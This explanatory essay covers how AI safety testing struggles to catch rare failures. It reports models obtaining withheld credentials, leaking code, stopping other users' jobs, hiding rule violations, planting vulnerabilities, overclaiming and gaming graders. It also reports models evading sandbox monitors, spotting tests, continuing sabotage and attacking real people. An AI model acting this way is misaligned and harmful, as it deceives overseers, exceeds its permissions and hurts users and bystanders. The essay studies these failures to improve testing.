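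In July 2026, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that some testers were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The published testing periods only partly support this. AISI's time with new Claude Opus models fell from 8 days to 3 working days between November 2025 and February 2026. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week to three weeks during 2025, then fell to two. The list stops in April 2026, so it would miss any later reductions.

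Researchers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testing groups and soon reach its limit on requests. A tester with five days of access may therefore get much less than five days of testing. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to the voluntary nature of access, which means testers need to stay on good terms with the companies.

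Preparing the test can also cost more than running it. A company asked the evaluation firm EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, undisclosed software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that his team would have to buy information about these flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a benchmark with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model attempted it. One AI company suggested that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead.

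### Claude Opus 4.6 and the case for short tests

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly working against their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. It received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

In preliminary tests Apollo saw no flagrant misalignment, but the model's output often included remarks that it was probably being tested. This evaluation awareness made the good behaviour hard to interpret, since the model might behave differently outside tests. Apollo concluded that it would learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. In a summary that Anthropic published, Apollo stated that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

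Apollo needed new scenarios that the model would not recognise, so extra testers running the same scenarios would not have solved its problem. Someone had to design and check the new scenarios before testing could begin.

AISI reached conclusions about Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 working days, which is the best evidence that a short test can be enough when a model closely resembles one that testers already know. AISI was looking for attempts to sabotage AI safety research and found none. It already had results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for comparison. It also measured a clear drop in refusals to help with safety research, from 60 per cent of interactions with Opus 4.5 to 26 per cent with Opus 4.6. AISI tested an early version of the model and later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final one.

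The EU Code uses similar reasoning. A company can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if its new model is at least as safe as a reference model that has already passed a full assessment or was on the market before the Code. The new model must not raise materially different risk scenarios, and its scores on quick capability benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's. The company must also not know of any other change likely to make the risk materially worse.

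This reasoning works best when the danger comes from a model's capabilities. A model with no more knowledge of virology than its predecessor is unlikely to be much better at teaching it. The reasoning is weaker for safety recipes, because one recipe can make a model's refusals much easier to get around than another does, even when both leave its capabilities unchanged. Capability benchmarks would not reveal the difference, so the company would not know of any change to report unless it had already looked for one.

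Opus 4.6 also differs from its close predecessor, Opus 4.5, in a way that matters for testing. Anthropic's automated audits rated the two comparable on most core safety measures. But when AISI showed each model a single conversation and asked whether it was a test, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.5 only 12.5 per cent. AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, that a model might behave differently in them than when given a real opportunity for sabotage, and that sabotage might be extremely rare. Three days can therefore be enough to repeat a prepared test on a similar model if the test still works on that model, but checking whether it does may take much longer.

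Outside testers could do more of that preparation in advance if they worked inside the company during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement and says that tests of a nearly finished model come too late for some dangers. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing, before any release.

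Leading AI companies committed in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had given METR such access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, though Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argued that the terms fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

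Working inside a company can shorten the wait for access, but the experiments still take time. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is due to last four months. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo may not be able to tell whether OpenAI's models could act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it if they did.

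## Why short safety tests miss serious failures

In February 2026, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing an early version of Claude Mythos Preview before letting staff use it as an agent on internal systems. Previously, Anthropic had given staff access to new models as soon as they passed the tests it runs during training. Mythos Preview was so much more capable than earlier models that Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not damage those systems.

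Anthropic says staff from its alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security teams ran about a dozen checks in parallel. An automated auditor tried the model in invented scenarios. The team also tested a version of the model after suppressing its internal signs of recognising a test. Other checks measured how well the model could evade monitoring, whether it underperformed on purpose in tests of dangerous skills, and how much it could work out without writing down its reasoning. The team replayed a week of real prompts from internal coding work, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's root cryptographic keys.

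The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal the weights or keys even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at finishing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes claimed to have completed steps that it had made up. Staff got access on 24 February.

Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. In several cases the model obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, some by inspecting the memory of running programs. It posted internal code on a public web page against a user's wishes. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, it stopped every user's similar jobs. In a few rare cases it broke a rule and then tried to hide the violation, once by keeping its edits out of a project's change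 history.

Anthropic later acknowledged that the 24-hour review had missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only in monitored use. It still thinks the model had no hidden goal and was taking reckless shortcuts to finish its users' tasks. So Anthropic may have reached the right conclusion on the review's main question and still passed a model that later leaked internal material and interfered with other people's work.

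Anthropic says the worst behaviours were missed mainly because they were rare and appeared in long tasks. It also found signs that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in any review harder to interpret.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

Anthropic's automated monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01 per cent of the model's completions (single responses), and clearly dishonest actions in less than 0.0002 per cent. In some of the dishonest cases, staff had asked the model to look for vulnerabilities in a piece of software, and it inserted one and presented it as one it had found.

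A short calculation gives the number of trials a tester needs to catch behaviour this rare. Suppose a failure occurs with probability $p$ on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

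When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so the bound is $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A tester who reads 548 conversations and finds no failures can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/548, or about 0.55 per cent. A rate below that can still be a serious problem. If the true rate were 0.01 per cent, the tester would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing a failure.

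The same formula gives the number of trials needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour at least once. Testing whether a new recipe has made the behaviour rarer takes many more trials. The last column of the table gives the number needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a recipe has halved the rate, using a standard two-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

| Failure rate per trial | Trials to see one failure | Trials per recipe to detect a halving |
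|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | about 4,700 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 470,000 |
| 0.0002% | about 1.5 million | about 23.5 million |

These figures assume that the tester recognises every failure. If a judge model catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles to $6/n$. The figures also assume that every trial carries the same independent risk, but real failures often cluster.

Four incidents in cybersecurity tests show how a short safety test can miss a serious failure. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. To find similar cases, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. All four occurred in evaluations built by one partner, so someone could have read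 millions of transcripts from other tests without finding an incident this severe.

The bound also applies only to the kind of trial the tester ran. Testers usually provoke a model on purpose, because if a scenario makes a failure 100 times more likely, they need only about a hundredth as many trials to see one. The rate they measure therefore doesn't describe ordinary use. For example, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no spontaneous sabotage by Mythos Preview or three other Claude models across 297 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the rule of three puts a model's sabotage rate in such scenarios below about 1 per cent. The rate in everyday research could be higher or lower, since it offers different opportunities for sabotage.

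AISI also ran a test that skips the rare first step. It gave each model a task history in which an agent had already begun to sabotage the research, and recorded what the model did next. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4 per cent of the time, Opus 4.6 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 never. Detecting a difference between 7 and 3 per cent takes about 460 trials per model, which is few enough to run in a search. But AISI considers it unclear whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it.

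### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A yes-or-no result doesn't show how likely a failure is. One jailbreak may have a one-in-a-thousand chance of working on each try and another a one-in-a-billion chance, but if both fail when tried once, the test records two identical refusals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this chance directly and calls it the query's elicitation probability. The paper uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample of queries to forecast the highest one in a much larger sample.

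To do this, they convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and keep the ten highest scores. If $\psi(n)$ is the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, extreme value theory (the statistics of unusually large observations) suggests that the top scores should lie close to a straight line:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi(n) + b$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten scores and extends the line to larger values of $n$. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the probability's exponent by the same proportion. If the riskiest query in 100 has a $10^{-6}$ chance of producing a harmful answer and the riskiest in 1,000 has a $10^{-4}$ chance, the exponent has shrunk by a third. At the same rate, the riskiest query in 10,000 has about a 0.2 per cent chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 has about a 1.7 per cent chance. A developer who had tested only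 1,000 queries would have good reason to worry about launching the model.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests, written by another model, for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

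The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If 72 per cent of them were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or more than 3,000-fold.

The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did, and Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt to the model's responses. To limit computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, such as a statement that mixing two household products makes a toxic gas, although a model could give the same help in other words. With errors this large, a developer cannot use the forecasts to determine whether one recipe carries half the risk of another. The forecasts are more useful as a warning that a recipe with a clean test result may still fail at scale.

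### Replaying real conversations

Developers with many users can avoid the gap between provocative tests and ordinary use by testing on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, remove identifying details and cut each one off before a model response. The new model then writes that response. Automated graders can use these responses to estimate how often each kind of bad behaviour will occur after release, and OpenAI can later check the estimates against real traffic.

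In trials with GPT-5 models, the replay correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. The figure for standard benchmarks was 54 per cent, barely better than chance, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. AlgeriaTech also reports that the method replayed 1.3 million conversations and exposed a new misbehaviour in GPT-5.1, "calculator hacking", that traditional tests had missed.

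A developer choosing between recipes needs to know the direction of change. But successive released models often differ a lot, while two recipes applied to the same starting model may produce models that differ much less, so the 92 per cent figure may not hold in a search for recipes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to red-teaming and targeted tests.

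Replay also cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, or 0.0005 per cent, according to *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). The dishonest actions that Anthropic found in less than 0.0002 per cent of completions would be too rare for replay to measure.

Old conversations also show only how people used the old model. Anthropic points out that people give a more capable model harder jobs, wider permissions and less supervision. The week of coding prompts it replayed dated from before staff had Mythos Preview, so those prompts could not include the jobs staff would later give the new model. Outside testers usually cannot see a developer's private conversations. They can replay a public collection such as WildChat instead, but its users may not resemble the developer's.

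### Failures that appear only in long tasks

Many of the Mythos Preview incidents began when the model met an obstacle midway through a job, such as a missing credential or a command that stopped working. A short conversation may never reach that point. A tester has to let the model work long enough to get stuck, and then see what it does.

This makes every trial slower. If a failure appears in one in 10,000 long tasks, the tester must run 30,000 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With 1,000 copies of the model running at once, one-hour tasks would take 30 hours, which is longer than Anthropic's review, and eight-hour tasks would take ten days. A day-long task in MLE-Bench costs about $73 on the estimate given earlier, so testing a single recipe on 30,000 of them would cost about $2.2 million.

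Long tasks are also difficult to simulate. An automated auditor that simulates a computer has to invent files, command outputs and error messages, and keep them consistent for hours. Anthropic found that its auditor struggled to do this for very long transcripts. Giving more people access to the model would have exposed it to more varied work, but the review was meant to keep the model away from most people until it had passed.

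Training provides long tasks that a developer has already paid for. Anthropic used automated tools to review several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos Preview's training. In about 0.05 per cent of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would let it skip part of the task. It succeeded in about 0.01 per cent of episodes. Anthropic had therefore seen some related behaviour during training, but did not know how it would carry over to real use, and a larger sample would not have settled that.

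One way to run longer tests is to extend replay to agents. A log of old conversations is not enough for this, because the new model may run a command that the old one never tried, and the log has no result for it. OpenAI's extension to agentic coding uses simulated tool calls to supply the missing results, which brings back some of the difficulty of faking a computer convincingly. Anthropic plans to run more of its tests inside the software its agents actually use, and to rehearse the 24-hour review on an earlier version of each model so that technical faults don't take up review time.

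The alternative is to release the model in stages and watch it closely, which is how Anthropic found the incidents. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that testing before deployment remains necessary but should no longer be the main form of control. They would rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. This is sensible for a finished model but helps much less in a search for recipes, because a developer cannot deploy a model trained with each candidate recipe inside the company to see what goes wrong.

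Monitoring may also become less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the research, describes a test in which AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, and AISI tested it without its safeguards, so the result measures the model's ability to evade a monitor and gives little idea of how often it would do so in use.

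### Models that recognise a test

More trials and longer trials help only if the model behaves in them as it would in use. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for evaluation awareness inside Mythos Preview. In about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite, it found awareness of a possible test that the model had not mentioned in its written reasoning. Verma and Tkeshelashvili note that this awareness rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical information, where developers most need to trust the result.

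In December 2026, AISI published a much higher figure for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers AISI's pre-release tests of several companies' models, and 凤凰网科技 reports that in one test Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs.

The test awareness rates of 29 and 96 per cent for the two models are not directly comparable. Anthropic and AISI used different scenarios, and a test built around a dramatic chance to misbehave is easier to recognise than a broad mix of conversations. Anthropic also searched the model's internal activity with a method it had not applied to earlier models.

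The definition of awareness matters just as much. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter score that Anthropic used for Mythos 5.2. It counts a transcript only if the model internally treats the situation as a test and this affects a real choice it makes. The scores were 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Because these four figures come from one method, they are better evidence of a rise than the two headline numbers, and they show a much smaller rise.

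### How recognising a test changes behaviour

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six models behaved worse in the tests, the opposite of the obvious worry that a model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the purpose of the test.

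Hsu and Arnesen then told models that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference. Telling a model the correct purpose of the evaluation raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate. A model that thinks a safety test measures persistence, for instance, might continue despite a warning that it would respect in ordinary work.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, got a different result from a newer Anthropic model. The experiment used a honeypot, a task that offers an obvious chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it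 very tentative. The two studies may also conflict less than they seem to, because a line about measuring "agent behaviour" gives away something about the purpose of the test as well as the fact that it is one.

A second result from peralice is more worrying for anyone choosing recipes by their test scores. Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task that happened to have a flawed scoring system, it exploited the flaws. peralice's impression was that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. A search guided by the honeypot scores would have rewarded a recipe for making the model better at spotting honeypots.

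Bad behaviour is easier to interpret. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer who dismissed such results would be trusting the model to know when it was in a simulation, which it got wrong in this case.

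### More realistic scenarios

If models recognise tests because the tests look artificial, making them more realistic should help. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, started from Petri, an open-source tool in which one model simulates the users and computer that another model interacts with. Without further guidance, the simulating model produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. Souly and colleagues studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sends to Anthropic's servers, and built a copy of the agent's tools and instructions.

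They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one from AISI staff's real use of Claude Code and one from the simulation, and asked which was the test. When both contained ordinary programming tasks, the best model was right only 62 per cent of the time, and most did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

In scenarios with an opportunity for sabotage, the new simulation made the scenarios seem less like tests, but the models could still tell them from real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the new simulation less test-like than the original Petri 74 per cent of the time, and every model tested mentioned the possibility of a test less often. Still, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that possibility unprompted in 17.1 per cent of these scenarios when it reasoned before answering, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 per cent. All four models could also reliably tell AISI's later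 set of 297 scenarios from real use when asked.

Souly and colleagues explain this by separating the environment from the task. Better tools and more natural users can make the environment convincing. But if a company has never asked a model to help retrain its own replacement, a model that receives such a request has good reason to suspect a test, however realistic the files look. They argue that this suspicion would matter less if the same request also came up in real work, because the model would be suspicious there too. Testers can't count on that for dangers that have not yet arisen in real use.

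### Suppressing test recognition inside the model

Researchers can use interpretability to test a model that would otherwise recognise the scenario. They find a pattern of internal activity that accompanies test recognition, weaken it while the model runs, and repeat the test. If the model behaves much worse, its earlier good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. The method needs no new scenarios, so it was quick enough for Anthropic to include in its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

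That review still missed the worst behaviours. This is weak evidence about suppression, because suppression can only make a difference once a model reaches a situation in which it would fail. The bigger problem is knowing how far to trust the result. Researchers may have weakened only part of the pattern, or disturbed something else that affects the model's behaviour, and the altered model is not the one people will use.

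For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, test awareness changed the model's behaviour. Forecasting and replay have published error rates that a developer can weigh. To get an error rate for suppressing test awareness, a developer would have to compare the altered model's behaviour in tests with the ordinary model's behaviour in real use, across enough models to see whether the first predicts the second.

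## How slow tests limit the number of recipes tried

When a developer tries safety recipes one at a time, the cycle time $T$ is the sum of the time it takes to propose a recipe, train a model and score it:

$$T = t_{\text{propose}} + t_{\text{train}} + t_{\text{score}}$$

If the developer has a total time $A$ for the search, the number of trials that can follow one another is $N = A/T$.

Suppose an AI agent proposes recipes almost instantly, training takes 30 minutes and a set of quick benchmarks takes 10. Each trial then takes 40 minutes, so 72 consecutive trials fit in 48 hours. If a 24-hour test replaces the benchmarks, each trial takes 24.5 hours and about two fit in the same period. If the test takes four weeks, roughly what Ofcom's example team would need for each further model, about 13 trials fit in a year.

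Assuming that proposals are instant overstates how many methods can be tried. Chen and colleagues' agents spend time choosing and writing up each method. A team of five scored roughly 150 methods in up to 48 hours, whereas five 40-minute loops repeating in parallel for the full 48 hours would allow 360.

When a developer runs fewer trials, the improvement from picking the best recipe shrinks by a smaller proportion than the number of trials. If the safety of proposed recipes followed a bell curve, the developer proposed them blindly and the scores contained no error, the best of 72 recipes would on average be about 2.4 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 13 about 1.7. Cutting the number of trials by 82 per cent would therefore reduce the improvement by about 30 per cent. But in practice developers use earlier scores to choose the next recipe, and a slow test takes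 away most of their chances to do so.

### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to that step's share of the total time. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after a paper about computer design, Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*. If a step takes up a share $p$ of the cycle and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

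$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Training takes up 75 per cent of the 40-minute cycle, so halving the training time makes that cycle 1.6 times faster. With the 24-hour test, training takes up 2 per cent of the cycle, and halving the training time makes the cycle about 1 per cent faster. Even instant training would make it only 2 per cent faster, while halving the test time would nearly double its speed.

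| Test in each cycle | Cycle time | Trials in a year | Gain in speed from halving training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-minute benchmarks | 40 minutes | 13,140 | 60% |
| 24-hour test | 24.5 hours | 358 | 1% |
| Four-week test | 28 days | 13 | 0.04% |

Similarly, a developer who waits four weeks for each result gains very little from an agent that invents recipes faster than people do, unless the agent also invents better ones. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the example of a research project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 per cent of the time. Doing both 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5 per cent.

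### Running trials in parallel

With more GPUs, a developer can train and score $k$ recipes at once, which raises the total number of trials to $kA/T$. The number of rounds is still $A/T$, because nobody can learn from a batch until it finishes. A developer who put 36 models at a time through the 24-hour test would complete 72 trials in about two days, as many as the 40-minute loop allows, but could use earlier results only when choosing the second 36 recipes.

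How much this matters depends on what the developer is looking for. Suppose the best share of refusals in the training data lies somewhere between 0 and 40 per cent, and the developer can run 12 trials. For simplicity, assume the scores have no noise and rise to a single peak.

- Twelve evenly spaced trials run at once would narrow the answer to a range of about 6 percentage points.
- Two batches of six would narrow it to about 3 points.
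- Twelve trials run one after another, each placed in the light of the last, could narrow it to about 0.2 points.

With a four-week test, these searches would take 4, 8 and 48 weeks. For a single setting, most developers would accept the 3-point range to save 40 weeks. But a recipe has many settings that interact, and trying every combination of four settings with six values each would take 1,296 models. The more settings there are, the more a developer depends on earlier results to avoid wasting trials.

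Chen and colleagues have a little evidence that sharing results helps the search. They normally have five agents work on the same problem and read one another's findings in a shared forum. When they removed the forum from a search for recipes against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the best recipe closed 17.1 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, down from 23.3 per cent. They ran each version only once, so the difference could be chance. Five agents all waiting for a slow test would be in a similar position to those without a forum, since none would have a result to share.

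Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once, but that each experiment contains steps that have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell's example is a robot factory, where no number of engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test more ideas in parallel. For the same reason, a developer of safety recipes would want a quick test that predicts the slow one's result.

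Human testers are also much harder to add than GPUs. Running the 40-minute loop on 12 GPUs at once costs about $20 at the $2.50 an hour given earlier. To red-team 12 models at once, a developer would need 12 teams like Ofcom's, or 144 people, and about 1,200 person-days of work. The teams could swap models to even out differences in skill, but that would take longer.

### Sending only the finalists to the slow test

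The calculations so far assume that every recipe goes through the slow test. A sensible developer would instead test in stages, scoring every candidate with inexpensive tests and sending only the best to slower ones. Perlitz and colleagues did this to rank models on HELM, and Chen and colleagues do it for safety recipes. In the latter work, agents compete on one set of benchmarks, and the researchers then choose whichever of the leading recipes does best on a benchmark the agents never saw. Finally, they run an automated audit, which gives a fairer estimate of how well the chosen recipe works because it plays no part in the choice.

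Developers can try far more recipes if they screen them with a quick test and give only the best one the slow test. A 48-hour search through 72 recipes, followed by a four-week test of the winner, takes 30 days. Giving all 72 the four-week test one after another would take five and a half years. In a year, a developer could complete 12 of these 30-day rounds and try 864 recipes, compared with 13 if every recipe had the slow test. With enough testers, several finalists could go through the slow test at the same time. How many to include depends on how closely the quick score tracks the slow test's result.

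OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, uses a similar arrangement for models approaching release. Every model it covers goes through automated tests. An internal safety group reviews the results and can ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI's reason is that it now releases models more often and needs tests that can keep up.

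If the automated scores stay below their thresholds, OpenAI's safety group may decide that no further work is necessary, so an automated test that misses a danger could also prevent the deep dive that would have exposed the mistake. OpenAI plans periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, which should catch some of these cases. Recipe searches have a similar weakness, because the quick test can throw out the best recipe and a slow test of the finalists would never reveal the mistake. A developer can guard against this by adding a few rejected recipes, chosen at random, to the slow test.

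### The inner search and the outer correction loop

A developer using staged testing runs two loops. In the inner search, the developer changes the recipe to raise the quick score. In the outer correction loop, they use a slow test to check whether the quick score was right, repair it if necessary and search again. Staged testing raised the number of recipes tried in a year from 13 to 864, but the number of slow results fell from 13 to 12.

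In the earlier example, a refusal count missed both role-play attacks and the over-refusal of nurses' questions. The developer has to add role-play attacks and medical questions to the quick test, check that the new version catches both problems in the old models, and run the search again. The new winner then needs its own four-week test, because it may have a weakness that the revised quick test also misses.

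If each repair takes a week and the quick test has three flaws, the total time depends on whether the slow test exposes the flaws together or one at a time. If it exposes all three at once, the developer needs two rounds and one repair, or 67 days. If each flaw stays hidden until the developer has fixed the previous one, the developer needs four rounds and three repairs, or 141 days. The inner searches take up only 8 of those 141 days, so making them twice as fast would save 3 per cent of the total.

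A longer slow test can save time overall, because a developer who shortens the test by narrowing it may need extra rounds. A two-week test that exposed one flaw at a time would bring the total to 85 days, compared with 67 days for a four-week test that exposed all three.

While testers run a four-week test, the developer could use the 40-minute loop to try another 1,008 recipes. If the quick score turned out to be wrong, the developer could rescore the saved models with a repaired test. At 10 minutes per model, this would take 168 GPU-hours and cost about $420. Some of the models might do well, but the search favored recipes that raised the flawed score, so they may all share the weakness it missed.

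### Whether capability work faces the same delay

Slow safety tests also delay capability recipes, but mostly at the end of development. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before release. The framework requires safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level, which a model would reach if, for example, it could find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Below that level, researchers can keep improving the next recipe on quick benchmarks while testers examine the last one.

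Leading AI companies also often use new models internally to speed up their research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers and policy experts. One company employee had used internal AI tools to produce about a thousand environments for training future models. Some safety checks come before this internal use. OpenAI requires safeguards before large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability. Anthropic's 24-hour review delayed its staff's access to Mythos Preview, but a one-day delay for each new model slows research much less than a one-day delay for each recipe would.

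The slow test also measures the intended improvement when the recipe is for safety, but not when it is for capability. A model trained to be better at maths is still better at maths if it fails a red-team exercise, and the developer may be able to keep the recipe and add a safeguard. If a model trained to resist jailbreaks fails, the improvement the developer was searching for may not exist.

Some capability tests are slow as well. Hugging Face describes The Well, a collection of physics simulations on which researchers test new neural network designs. Training one model takes 12 hours on one GPU, and a full evaluation of a design requires 80 such runs and costs about $2,400. With 80 GPUs, a researcher could do all the runs at once and finish in 12 hours, but an eight-week laboratory trial with novices can't be shortened this way.

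Experiments would limit the speed of capability research even if AI did all the thinking, according to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). Forethought asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a human. The researchers expected the computing power needed for experiments to remain a bottleneck. Capability research therefore faces a similar delay, though more or faster chips can reduce much of it.

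### Arguments from automated alignment research

Researchers who want AI to take over alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as intended) disagree about how serious the difference is. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is fairly optimistic about the experimental part of the field because alignment researchers, unlike biologists, can test models at computer speed, and their experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments. They can also measure progress on some safety problems with a number, such as the rate of reward hacking. Carlsmith adds that capability research also involves judgment and interpretation, so the difficulty of evaluating research may slow the automation of both.

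This is right about failures that appear in short runs. Chen and colleagues' searches, for example, score every recipe on safety benchmarks. But Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures may appear only during days of agentic work and may take many long runs to observe reliably. They expect alignment research to keep progressing, though perhaps more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

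*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts alignment with capability research, where researchers can usually measure the result they want and so can train, test and adjust in a tight loop. In alignment, the result that matters is whether a deployed model acts against its developers' intentions, and nobody can safely deploy a sufficiently powerful model to find out. Experiments eventually corrected physicists' belief in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light. The paper argues that developers of superintelligent AI could not count on this kind of correction, because a mistaken safety assessment might lead them to release a dangerous system before they discovered the error. Faster testing of the usual kind would not solve this problem.

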